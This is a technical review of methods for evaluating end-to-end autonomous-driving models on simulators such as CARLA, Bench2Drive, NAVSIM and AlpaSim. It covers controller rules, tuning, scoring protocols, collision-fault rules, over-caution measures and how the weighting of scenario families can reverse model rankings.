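The hand-written speed rules that keep Lao Siji from spinning out also explain its lead over py123d_garage. AlpaSim scores a run zero if the car has an at-fault collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from the route. Otherwise, the run scores up to 1, depending on progress. The table shows the average scores.

| What controls the car | Lao Siji | py123d_garage |
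|---|---|---|
| All of Lao Siji's rules | 0.908 | Not possible |
| Lao Siji's rules without the limit for a vehicle ahead | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| Lao Siji's raw plan; py123d_garage as its developers run it | 0.785 | 0.774 |

With the raw plan, the difference is +0.011, and the 95% interval (-0.035 to +0.058) includes zero. The rule that matters most slows the car for a vehicle ahead. Without it, Lao Siji's at-fault front collisions rose from 15 scenes to 76. The rule needs an estimate of the other vehicle's position and speed. Lao Siji inherited this estimate from openpilot, but py123d_garage doesn't produce one. Gao and colleagues therefore have good evidence that their system is safer in these scenes, but not that their network plans better than py123d_garage's.

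Control code can also help a model without the model's developers noticing. Bench2Drive's default controller calculates one steering angle toward a point about 4 metres along the model's planned path and another toward the route's target point. It uses the target-point angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off its planned path. The rule is meant to steady the car, but in some scenarios it replaced the model's steering in more than half of the frames. It can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle, because a swerve needs the larger angle.

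When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched the rule off on the ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and VAD's barely changed. They then tested both models on all 220 routes, with the target points corrected as well, and VAD scored 46.18 to UniAD's 37.58. *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had listed UniAD ahead, at 45.81 to 42.35. The two sets of scores come from different teams, so the controller may not be the only cause of the reversal, but the ten-route test shows that it can have a large effect. Of the eight models that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined, only these two use the default controller.

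Some teams compete mainly on the layer between a model's planned path and the car's controls. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes a program that needs no training and won first place in a HUGSIM competition. It keeps the end of the planned path fixed and adjusts the earlier points so that a car can follow them. A comparison of methods should run every network through the same controller, but a comparison of systems can let each keep its own as long as the report says so.

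### Computing speed and memory

CARLA tests normally pause the simulated world while the model computes, so a slow model is not penalised for its delay. In measurements by Li and colleagues, DriveAdapter, an older camera and LiDAR model, took 0.89 seconds to produce a plan, and VAD took 0.22 seconds. On a road, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 12 metres while DriveAdapter computed and about 3 metres while VAD did.

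Li and colleagues' planning times for DriveAdapter, UniAD and VAD aren't directly comparable, because they ran the models on three different graphics cards. Software also affects planning time. For their own model, Hydra-NeXt, a faster implementation of one standard operation cut the time per plan from 1.00 to 0.53 seconds on the same card. A fair test runs all models on the same card and lets traffic keep moving while they compute.

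KE:SAI criticises NAVSIM because a model can do well on it while needing far more memory than a car has or taking too long to plan. Lao Siji, by contrast, needs 1.3 GiB of memory and typically takes 42 milliseconds per plan on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020.

Planning in finer time steps can improve the driving score as well as the realism. One part of Hydra-NeXt generates sequences of steering and speed commands. When Li and colleagues increased the rate from two commands per second to ten, the driving score rose from 61.95 to 65.89. Requiring every model to use the same time step could handicap some of them, so for whole systems it is fairer to set a common upper limit on computing time than a common time step.

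### Tuning effort

Developers have usually spent months working on a new method, while they run the methods they compare it with on default settings. *Bench2Drive-Plan* shows how much this can matter. It adapted Diffusion Planner, which was built for nuPlan, to Bench2Drive. The model represents each lane by a fixed number of points, and many Bench2Drive lanes are longer than 100 metres, so the points near the car were too far apart. Cutting each lane down to the part around the car raised the driving score from 37.80 to 58.78.

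The researchers then tuned VAD without changing its overall design. They had it predict positions instead of steps between positions, gave the planning error more weight in training, and made the planner ignore objects that the network predicted with low confidence. These changes raised its score from 44.31 to 56.38. Gains of 12 and 21 points from tuning are larger than many published gaps between competing designs, so a new method's lead over an untuned one is weak evidence that the new method is better.

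Developers also tune a model when they choose among versions of it. Gao and colleagues used the same 433 scenes to choose Lao Siji's training recipe, speed rules and submitted version, and to compare it with py123d_garage, which they ran unchanged. This probably inflates Lao Siji's lead of 0.133 somewhat. Its third place in the AlpaSim competition is better evidence of its quality because the organisers kept the competition scenes private.

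### One metric name, several rules

Hydra-NeXt's driving score on the same 220 routes is 65.89 or 73.86, depending on the scoring protocol. The lower score is from the CARLA v2 protocol, which multiplies the score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly. The higher score is from the Bench2Drive protocol, which reports speed separately and allows more time to finish.

| Model | CARLA v2 protocol | Bench2Drive protocol |
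|---|---|---|
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 |
| DriveAdapter | 42.91 | 64.22 |
| TCP-traj | 36.78 | 59.90 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 |

Hydra-NeXt leads DriveAdapter by 22.98 points under one protocol and by 9.64 under the other, and Li and colleagues report the larger lead in their summary. The choice of protocol can also change which model ranks higher. TCP-traj, which uses a single front camera, scores just below UniAD under the CARLA v2 protocol but 14 points above it under the Bench2Drive protocol. TCP-traj drives much more slowly than UniAD relative to the surrounding traffic, so it gains much more when the Bench2Drive protocol removes the speed penalty.

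A benchmark's scoring rules can also change while its name stays the same. The organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard found that teams could raise their scores by stopping early, because each further infraction multiplied the penalty. They kept the routes and scenarios but replaced the multiplication with a linear formula, so scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

A metric can measure something different when its code is reused in another benchmark. Bench2Drive took its comfort score from nuPlan, which records ten times a second and measures rotation in radians. But Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, which records twenty times a second and uses degrees, so it almost always rated a moving car as uncomfortable and a stationary one as comfortable. Across eight models, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score and time spent standing still.

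The clearest case is open-loop testing on nuScenes. The VAD paper reported a collision rate of 0.21% and the UniAD paper reported 0.31%, so VAD looked safer. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic et al., 2024) recalculated VAD's rate under UniAD's rules, changing one rule at a time.

The largest change concerned averaging. To report the error three seconds ahead, UniAD's code took the error at exactly three seconds. VAD's code averaged the errors $L^t$ at six moments up to three seconds:

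$$L_{3s} = \frac{1}{6}\left(L^{0.5s} + L^{1s} + L^{1.5s} + L^{2s} + L^{2.5s} + L^{3s}\right)$$

VAD's own formula averages errors over the first three seconds. Early errors are small, so the average is much lower than the error at three seconds. VAD's plans were 1.98 metres from the human driver's position at three seconds, but the average was 1.05 metres. Measuring at three seconds instead of averaging also raised VAD's collision rate from 0.21% to 0.51%. Handling missing frames the way UniAD does reduced the rate to 0.44%, and leaving out pedestrians, as UniAD's code did, reduced it further to 0.38%. Weng and colleagues fixed a bug in UniAD and retrained it, and its rate under the same rules was 0.27%, which reversed the order of the two models.

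Both calculations also kept the ego vehicle's outline at a fixed angle when the car turned, and placed objects on a coarse grid of half-metre squares. Under UniAD's version of these rules, even the human drivers' recorded paths had a collision rate of 0.38%. When Weng and colleagues corrected both errors, the rate fell to zero. Scoring recorded human drives is a simple test of any new metric, because safe driving should pass.

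Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, list several of the same inconsistencies as a reason to score all models on one independent server. Incompatible rules for nuScenes are still in use. *ExploreVLA* (2026), for example, reports its model's average distance error as 0.44 metres under one protocol and 0.77 metres under another.

Anyone who has to change a protocol can measure the effect by running several models under both versions. *CRAFT* (2026) did this with five models after modifying Bench2Drive's rules. The ranking of the end-to-end models stayed broadly the same, and the scores varied less between runs.

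### Copied scores and reruns

Many papers run only their own model and copy other models' scores from earlier papers. Those scores can vary widely, as they do for VAD. Li and colleagues list 42.35 for it under the Bench2Drive protocol. The main results in *Bench2Drive-Plan* list 38.65, but when the same researchers tested a version of VAD themselves, it scored 44.31. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues got 46.18 with their corrected setup. A new model that scored 44 would beat VAD or lose to it depending on which number its developers copied.

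Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two benchmarks in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, using only scores copied from published tables. They excluded cases in which the two scores came from different versions of a model, and only eight of the 15 models had usable scores on both benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that the two scores in some remaining pairs may come from models that differ in network or training data.

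Sahu and colleagues copied the Bench2Drive scores from earlier papers and measured the Safe2Drive scores themselves. A difference in setup is unlikely to explain why both models did so much worse on Safe2Drive, but it could explain part of the lead that TFv6 lost there.

Copied scores are also usually averages. A paired comparison, which analyses the differences between two models scenario by scenario, needs the result for each scenario.

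Reruns avoid these problems but can introduce a new one. If researchers set up a rival's cameras or controller wrongly, the rival does badly, and they have little reason to look for the mistake. They can guard against this by reproducing a published result before producing new ones. Gao and colleagues ran py123d_garage through their own setup and compared its score in each scene with the published one. The average difference was +0.014, with a 95% interval from -0.009 to +0.037. Even the upper end of that interval is much smaller than their reported lead of 0.133 over this model, so a setup error is unlikely to explain the lead. The same check would have been too imprecise to support a lead of 0.03. They report the check only for py123d_garage, so their results for the other rivals are less certain.

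### The AlpaSim 2026 challenge as a worked case

A competition can enforce many of these controls for every team. In the AlpaSim challenge, which NVIDIA runs with KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong, teams submit their model in a container, a package that includes all the software the model needs. The organisers then run it on their own computers in thousands of private scenes, which avoids copied scores and faulty reruns. Every model must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and aim to produce ten plans a second.

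NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) limits each team to three official submissions per calendar month, including any that fail to run, and bars people from joining more than one team. Teams can practise as much as they like on public scenes, so even with the quota they can put different amounts of effort into tuning.

The challenge has two tracks with different data rules. On the nuPlan track, teams competing for prizes may use only public data and public model weights. On the other track, which uses a larger and more varied dataset, teams may use private data if they describe it in general terms. The other track therefore compares whole systems, while the nuPlan track is closer to a comparison of methods, although teams can still choose different public data. Teams on both tracks may choose some of the controller's settings.

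In October, while the competition was running, the organisers corrected a bug that had failed cars for leaving their route corridor when they hadn't. They rescored every existing submission and kept the old rankings available for comparison. After teams raised concerns about the timing of a new py123d_garage release, the organisers moved the nuPlan deadline from October 31 to November 16 so that everyone could build on the release.

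The leading teams in each track get extra final runs, a sensible way to reduce the effect of chance. But on the larger track, the organisers planned to use an additional image-processing model only in the final runs, so teams qualified under slightly different conditions from those that decided the result.

### What a report should disclose

Most published comparisons can't control everything, but they can tell readers what differed. A report should state:

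- whether it compares complete systems or methods;
- the exact version of each model, including its configuration, the weights file and the number of training seeds;
- each model's sensors, and any information from the simulator that a real car wouldn't have;
- the form of the route hints, how far ahead they are, and whether they come from a recorded human drive;
- the training data, who or what drove in it, whether the model practised in the test simulator, and how many test scenes come from the same recordings;
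- the controller and any hand-written rules, ideally with a second result that uses a common controller;
- the graphics card, the time per plan, the memory used, and whether the simulator waits for the model;
- how many versions the researchers tried, which scenarios they used to choose among them, and how much tuning the rival models received;
- the version of the simulator and scoring code, the name of the protocol, and any changes to it;
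- which scores the researchers copied and which they measured, with the result of a reproduction check for each rerun model;
- the result of every run in a public file, including runs that the researchers excluded and why.

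## What counts as unsafe behaviour in a single run?

Two scoring programs can score the same run differently. Each program checks the run for a list of events, such as a collision or a red-light violation, then uses a formula to turn those events and the distance covered into a number. The choice of list or formula can change which model looks safer.

### Collisions and fault

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* bases the penalty for a collision on whether the car hit a pedestrian, another vehicle or a static object, and has no rule about fault. Other benchmarks count only at-fault collisions, meaning those the scoring rules attribute to the ego vehicle, since a car waiting at a red light can do little about being hit from behind.

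Evaluations differ in how they assign fault for collisions. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), AlpaSim counts front and side impacts but not impacts from behind. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) counts a collision as the car's fault only if the other vehicle is in front of the car and the car is moving toward it, two conditions adapted from NAVSIM.

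*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows nuPlan's more detailed rules for deciding who is at fault in a collision. A car moving slower than 0.1 m/s is not at fault. A car is at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle. In side and rear impacts between moving vehicles, the car is at fault only if it was changing lanes, meaning it overlapped two lanes and was drifting sideways. Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts as at fault.

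If another car drifts sideways into an ego vehicle that is keeping to its lane, AlpaSim's rule counts this as an at-fault collision, but the nuPlan rules don't.

Rear impacts are harder to judge when the other vehicles only repeat their recorded movements, because the car behind can't brake in response. Counting these collisions would penalise the model for a limitation of the simulator. Ignoring them would let a model brake hard for no reason without penalty, although this could cause a crash on a real road.

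Whether we count only at-fault collisions or all collisions can affect the results of many runs. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a team in the AlpaSim competition tested its model on 150 scenes with and without an automatic emergency brake. Without the brake, 35 scenes ended in an at-fault collision. With it, 9 of these scenes still did, 9 earned a full score, 11 ended with another vehicle hitting the car from behind, and 6 ended in other failures, such as leaving the road. The brake prevented 26 of the 35 at-fault collisions, but 20 of the 35 scenes still ended in a collision. The team reports the rear impacts separately, so readers can decide how to treat them.

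When simulated traffic reacts, it can cause crashes through its own mistakes. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) provides rules for identifying these crashes. A simulated vehicle is at fault if, for example, its front bumper hit the ego vehicle or it had already left the road. It is not at fault if it was stopped or if the ego vehicle was behind it.

Most scores also ignore how severe a collision was. In the Safe2Drive scenario with the child, SimLingo was going much faster than TFv6 at impact, but both get the same CARLA penalty. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* measures severity as the change in velocity the impact causes. Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan sort crashes into four levels by the speed difference at impact, from below 5 mph to above 15 mph.

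### Leaving the road, running red lights and blocking traffic

Whether a car counts as off the road depends on which part of it the program checks. AlpaSim records an off-road event when the car's outline touches a road edge while part of the car is outside the lane area, according to *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026). *ReactSim-Bench* checks only the centre point of simulated vehicles, so a car with two wheels on the pavement still counts as on the road.

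AlpaSim can also fail a car for leaving the 4-metre corridor around the recorded path, even if the car did nothing dangerous and only took a different but valid route. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026), from another competition team, therefore counts at-fault collisions and off-road exits as incidents and reports corridor exits separately. The checks can also contain errors. NVIDIA reports that in some AlpaSim scenes even a car that followed the recorded human path could trigger a violation, until the organisers fixed the problem.

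Some scores leave out traffic rules. CARLA penalises running a red light, but the scene score in AlpaSim and the original score in NAVSIM have no term for it. A car that runs a red light and hits nothing can therefore get full marks on either. Wang and colleagues note that the second version of NAVSIM's score adds penalties for red lights and for driving in the wrong direction. That version does not penalise a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too.

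A car can also cause trouble by not moving. CARLA ends a run if the model takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. Some scenarios can block the car indefinitely, so after four minutes the simulator clears the way and applies a penalty.

### Near misses

A run without a collision may still have come close to one. The usual measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. For a car approaching a slower vehicle ahead, it is

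$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{ahead}}}$$

where $d$ is the gap between them. A car that is 12 metres behind and closing at 6 m/s has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The measure misses some dangers. If both cars drive at 100 km/h, three metres apart, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite, although the car behind could not stop in time if the one ahead braked hard.

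Crossing paths need another measure, post-encroachment time. This is the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it.

CARLA's driving score includes neither. In one of Bulat and colleagues' scenario families, cars had to pass between a vending machine and street barriers. TFv6, TF++ and BridgeDrive made 42 passes without contact. In 15 of them, the car cleared a barrier by less than 13 centimetres, the width allowed for a wing mirror, yet these runs still scored 86 to 97.

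### The formulas

As a formula, the driving score for one run is

$$\text{DS} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here $R$ is the percentage of the route completed and $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. In version 2.0 of the CARLA rules, the factor $p_j$ is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. Distance driven off the road adds nothing to the score.

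If a car completes 80% of a route, hits one parked car and runs one red light, its driving score is $80 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 = 33.6$. For the success rate, the run counts as a failure.

The linear rule that later replaced this product, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, sets the penalty to

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object and 0.40 for a red light. The same run now scores $80 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 38.1$.

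*NAVSIM* introduced the PDM score for its four-second plans:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

The no at-fault collisions score (NC) is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object, and 1 otherwise. Drivable area compliance (DAC) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The time-to-collision score (TTC) is 0 if the time to collision ever falls below a threshold. Ego progress (EP) is the car's progress compared with what a rule-based planner could safely achieve, and C measures comfort.

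When none of the events that set it to zero occurs, AlpaSim's scene score is

$$\min\left(\frac{p}{0.8},\, 1\right)$$

where $p$ is the car's progress relative to the human driver. A car that covers at least 80% of the human's distance gets full marks, which leaves some room for careful driving.

| Event | Driving score (CARLA 2.0) | PDM score | AlpaSim scene score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a vehicle | Multiplied by 0.60 | Zero if at fault | Zero if at fault |
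| Leaving the road | No points for that stretch | Zero | Zero |
| Running a red light | Multiplied by 0.70 | No effect | No effect |
| Low time to collision | No effect | Loses up to 5/12 | No effect |
| Little progress | Lower in proportion | Loses up to 5/12 | Lower below 80% of the human's distance |

### When driving on pays

The driving score can favour a car that crashes over one that stops. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, while a car that hits no one but stops for good after 45% of the same route scores 45. Version 2.1 leaves this unchanged, since the factor for one pedestrian collision is still $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, uses a similar product with much harsher factors of 0.2 for hitting a vehicle and zero for hitting a pedestrian.

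Scoring a collision as zero doesn't entirely remove the incentive to take risks. Suppose a car in AlpaSim has covered 40% of the human's distance and faces a risky manoeuvre. Stopping there scores 0.5, while driving on scores 1 if all goes well and 0 if the car causes a crash. Driving on therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of a crash is below 50%.

Bulat and colleagues ran seven driving systems (six learned models and the rule-based PDM-Lite) through their narrowing corridor between two parked cars. Each system had 12 runs in which the correct behaviour was to stop, with three traffic seeds at each of the four blocked widths.

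| System | Runs in which it stopped | Runs with contact | Average driving score on blocked widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 12 | 52.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 (first version) | 3 | 6 | 44.0 |
| TF++ | 12 | 0 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 1 | 39.2 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 0 | 39.1 |
| PDM-Lite | 12 | 0 | 37.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 12 | 36.1 |

SimLingo made contact and kept driving every time, and it got the highest score. The three systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6, because a car that stops before the blockage does not complete the rest of the route. BridgeDrive also never stopped, and once pushed a parked car 55 metres, but it came last, so driving through does not always lead to a high score. On the fully closed corridor, though, one BridgeDrive run scored 54.5, while TFv6 stopped correctly under the same traffic seed and scored 39.1.

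### Decision accuracy

Bulat and colleagues propose a measure that gives credit for stopping when stopping is correct. Besides estimating how often each system attempts a gap and how often it gets through cleanly, they calculate its decision accuracy:

$$\text{DA} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr[\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}] + \Pr[\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked}]\Big)$$

A system that always stops scores 0.5, and one that never stops scores at most 0.5. The overall figure averages three scenario families (the corridor and the two with left turns through oncoming traffic) because only these include cases where the car should stop or wait.

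| System | Decision accuracy | 95% interval | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.81 | 79.8 |
| TFv6 | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.68 | 75.5 |
| PlanT 2.0, first version | 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.61 | 72.6 |
| PlanT 2.0, third version | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 71.4 |
| TF++ | 0.49 | 0.41 to 0.57 | 59.5 |
| PlanT 2.0, second version | 0.47 | 0.42 to 0.50 | 70.4 |
| HiP-AD | 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.49 | 70.4 |
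| SimLingo | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.36 | 63.0 |
| BridgeDrive | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.35 | 71.8 |

The top three systems are the same by driving score and by decision accuracy, but BridgeDrive drops from fourth on driving score to last on decision accuracy. TF++, which stopped at every blocked width, has the lowest driving score but an average decision accuracy. Every system had trouble with oncoming traffic. Each one faced 29 gaps that were too short to use. PDM-Lite waited at 13 of them, TFv6 at 6 and BridgeDrive at 3, and the other learned models never waited.

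The systems at the two ends of this ranking stayed there when Bulat and colleagues changed their rules for which corridors and traffic gaps count as too small. Across those tests, PDM-Lite scored 0.70 to 0.83, TFv6 0.58 to 0.64, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive 0.22 to 0.33. The systems in between changed places, so their order means little.

Decision accuracy is also a single number that misses some differences in behaviour. The third version of PlanT 2.0 scored 0.50 because it passed cleanly through every usable gap and never stopped at a blocked one. A car that never moved would score the same. In a passable corridor, the measure also treats a car that does not enter and one that scrapes along the parked cars as equally wrong, although these failures are very different for a safety comparison.

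### Safety gained by standing still

Collision counts have the opposite weakness to the driving score, because a car can do well on them by not driving. Gao and colleagues compared seven models on HUGSIM, including the unmodified version of openpilot, from which they built Lao Siji. Openpilot had the best no-collision score, 0.819, but completed only 21.7% of the route on average. py123d_garage scored 0.793 on collisions and completed 52.2%. Gao and colleagues left openpilot out of their ranking because it often stalls, which inflates its safety scores. Openpilot had the lowest combined HUGSIM score, which includes progress, at 0.182 compared with 0.457 for py123d_garage.

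The PDM score reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the ego vehicle is standing on a clear road, a plan to stay there makes no progress but gets full marks for time to collision and comfort, so it scores $7/12$, or 0.58. A plan that makes full progress with one near miss also scores 0.58. AlpaSim would give the first plan zero because it makes no progress.

Another remedy is to measure incidents against distance. *Guarded Latent TransFuser* reports the distance driven per incident scene, so a car gains nothing from time spent standing still.

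A low driving score doesn't prove that a safe model is too cautious, however. Among eight models on NAVSIM, SafeDrive had the best results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but it came only fifth in driving score on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame its caution, which they say triggered penalties for slow driving and timeouts. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it on Bench2Drive. The scores they used also come from the Bench2Drive protocol, which reports slow driving separately instead of including it in the driving score. Timeouts may still have contributed, but caution is only one possible explanation.

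### Measuring over-caution directly

A comparison can measure caution directly instead of inferring it from a low score. Liu and colleagues argue that margins can be too wide as well as too narrow. A car that brakes earlier or harder than other drivers expect can slow traffic or cause someone to run into it.

Researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in 14 kinds of situation. They ran each test case three times and counted the case as failed if there was a collision in any run. They also rated each run without a collision as aggressive, assertive, normal, conservative or ultra-conservative, with separate ratings for different phases of the encounter, such as before and after a pedestrian had cleared the car's path.

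Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 situations but was overly cautious in most of those six. When another vehicle cut in, it over-reacted in 81% of runs. At a pedestrian crossing, it stopped more than 8 metres from the pedestrian (3 to 8 metres counted as normal) in 39% of runs. After the pedestrian had crossed, it waited several seconds in 71% of runs before driving on.

That caution didn't carry over to harder situations. When a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossed where there was no marked crossing, Autoware.Universe hit them in 79% of runs. A model can therefore be too cautious in easy scenarios and dangerous in difficult ones, and an average over both would hide this.

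### Penalising a failure to brake

The driving score may also give the same penalty to a driver who brakes too late and one who never brakes, even though the second may not have noticed the hazard. To address this, Sahu and colleagues' SafeDriving Score multiplies the driving score by 0.8 for every collision in which the car didn't slow down during the preceding 20 frames, or about one second. It also reduces the score when the car drifts out of its corridor, and it uses a factor of 0.5 for hitting cones, barrels and other work-zone equipment, instead of the usual factor for static objects.

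These changes lowered TFv6's Safe2Drive score by only 3.1 points and SimLingo's by 3.4. The final scores, 11.85 and 15.27, are much lower because Sahu and colleagues then multiply by a comfort score, 0.321 for TFv6 and 0.406 for SimLingo. Nearly all of SimLingo's lead therefore comes from smoother driving. The braking penalty has a loophole, since as defined it doesn't apply if the car slows even slightly before impact.

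### One score or several

Two models in Safe2Drive have almost equal driving scores, but separate counts show that they failed in different ways. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which each event occurred.

| Event | TFv6 | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 43 | 45 |
| Running a red light | 3 | 6 |
| Leaving the lanes of the route | 21 | 25 |
| Getting stuck | 33 | 19 |

TFv6 got stuck far more often, which may explain its lower success rate. The difference in red-light violations is only three runs and could easily be due to chance. A developer would fix these two models in different ways, but couldn't tell that from their driving scores.

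There is still a good case for a single score. A competition needs a ranking, and a combined score fixed in advance prevents researchers from choosing among ten measures and emphasising the one on which their model wins. It also reveals when a model avoids collisions by barely moving, as HUGSIM's score did with openpilot. The exact weights may not matter much among the best entries. *NAVSIM* tried equal weights for progress, time to collision and comfort, and the top three in its 2024 competition stayed the same. But that test kept the rule that a collision sets the score to zero, and the blocked corridor shows that the size of a collision penalty can matter a great deal.

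Safety comparisons are better when they report collisions, rule-breaking and progress separately and use a combined score only for ranking. They should also report how severe the collisions were and count rear impacts separately. Progress is needed even when safety is the only concern, because a low collision rate means little if the car hardly moved. The AlpaSim competition does part of this by publishing a safety metric alongside its capability score.

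## How are failure rates from different kinds of scenario combined?

Combining results from several kinds of scenario into one number requires deciding how much each kind should count. Safe2Drive weights every run equally, and three quarters of its runs took place in work zones. It reports 43 collisions for TFv6 and 45 for SimLingo, but a different mix of the same scenarios can reverse that ranking.

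### The weights in every overall figure

Suppose a model fails a share $p_f$ of its runs in scenario family $f$. An overall failure rate built from these shares has the form

$$P = \sum_f w_f\, p_f, \qquad \sum_f w_f = 1$$

where $w_f$ is the weight of family $f$. A paper that never mentions weights has still used some. If it divides all failures by all runs, each family's weight is its share of the runs, $w_f = n_f/n$, so the person who decided how many scenarios to write for each family also decided how much that family counts.

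*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports results on 345 HUGSIM scenarios (49 easy, 126 medium, 86 hard and 84 extreme) and weights each difficulty level by its number of scenarios, so medium scenarios account for 37% of the overall score and easy ones for 14%. The scenarios come from four collections of recorded drives. Waymo's supplies 128 of them and PandaSet's supplies 51, so a model that copes well with Waymo's cameras also has an advantage. Gao and colleagues used 436 HUGSIM scenarios, so their overall HUGSIM scores may be weighted differently from those on the set of 345.

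### Safe2Drive, family by family

Sahu and colleagues based their 75 work zones on a state transportation authority's guidelines and placed them in CARLA's towns. The layouts include lane changes, merges, exits, detours and forks, marked out with objects such as barrels. In the ten jaywalking scenarios, a child or an adult runs across the road in front of the car, or a pedestrian stands at an intersection. In the other 15, a person stays hidden until late, such as a child behind a stopped bus or a construction worker who runs out from behind a construction vehicle. All the routes have ordinary traffic, including police cars and ambulances.

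Sahu and colleagues kept only the routes with complete recordings from both models, so the 75:10:15 split may partly reflect which recordings were available. The last two rows of this table combine the same results with two different sets of weights.

| Family | Runs | Collisions, TFv6 | Collisions, SimLingo | Success rate, TFv6 | Success rate, SimLingo | Driving score, TFv6 | Driving score, SimLingo |
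|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 27 (36.0%) | 34 (45.3%) | 34.7% | 40.0% | 39.1 | 33.3 |
| Jaywalking | 10 | 7 (70.0%) | 5 (50.0%) | 40.0% | 60.0% | 40.6 | 55.8 |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 9 (60.0%) | 6 (40.0%) | 46.7% | 80.0% | 43.7 | 69.7 |
| All runs pooled | 100 | 43.0% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 48.0% | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| Equal weight per family | | 55.3% | 45.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 41.1 | 52.9 |

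TFv6 collides slightly less often than SimLingo when we pool the runs, but about 10 percentage points more often when we give each scenario family equal weight. Its collision rate is 9.3 points lower in work zones and 20 points higher in each of the other two families. Equal weighting reverses the ranking because it reduces the weight of work zones from 75% to 33%.

We can calculate where the order turns. Let $w$ be the weight of work zones, and let the other two families share the rest equally. TFv6 then averages 65% on the rest and SimLingo 45%, and the two overall rates are equal when

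$$0.360\,w + 0.650\,(1-w) = 0.453\,w + 0.450\,(1-w)$$

This gives $w \approx 0.68$. TFv6 has the lower collision rate only if work zones get more than about 68% of the weight, and in Safe2Drive they get 75%. How we divide the remaining weight doesn't matter, because the gap happens to be 20 points in both of the other families.

The turning point depends on the measure. For the driving score it is about 78%. Safe2Drive's 75% falls between this and the turning point for collisions, which is why TFv6 has both fewer collisions and a lower driving score than SimLingo. The success rate has no turning point, because SimLingo leads in all three families and so leads under any weights.

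The families other than work zones contain only 25 runs per model, and a later section tests whether gaps of this size exceed chance.

### Five ways to choose the weights

This table applies five weightings to the same collision counts. The exposure and severity figures used in the third and fourth rows are invented, because Safe2Drive does not include them.

| Weighting | Work zones / jaywalking / hidden | TFv6 | SimLingo | Question it answers |
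|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled runs | 75 / 10 / 15 | 43.0% | 45.0% | How many of these runs ended in a collision? |
| Equal families | 33 / 33 / 33 | 55.3% | 45.1% | How does the model do across the hazards on the designers' list? |
| Exposure | 90 / 5 / 5 | 38.9% | 45.3% | How often would it collide in the mix of hazards that drivers meet? |
| Exposure and severity | 47 / 26 / 26 | 51.3% | 45.2% | How much harm would its collisions do? |
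| Worst family | All on the worst | 70.0% | 50.0% | Is there a kind of hazard that it can't handle? |

SimLingo's overall figure barely changes across the first four rows because its collision rate is between 40% and 50% in every family. TFv6's rate ranges from 39% to 55%. An overall figure needs more explanation when a model's results vary more between families.

Pooling describes what happened in the test, and it makes the best use of the runs if the suite already has the intended mix of scenarios. But the pooled failure rate is a poor measure of safety, because anyone can change it by adding scenarios of one kind.

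Even with equal weights, how much each kind of scenario counts depends on how the designers divide scenarios into families. If we merged jaywalking and hidden road users into one pedestrian family, work zones would rise from a third of the weight to half. If we counted the five work-zone layouts as separate families, work zones would carry five sevenths of the weight (71%). That is above the turning point, so TFv6 would probably come out ahead, assuming the layouts have similar collision rates. Bench2Drive has the same problem because it divides merging into far more kinds than giving way.

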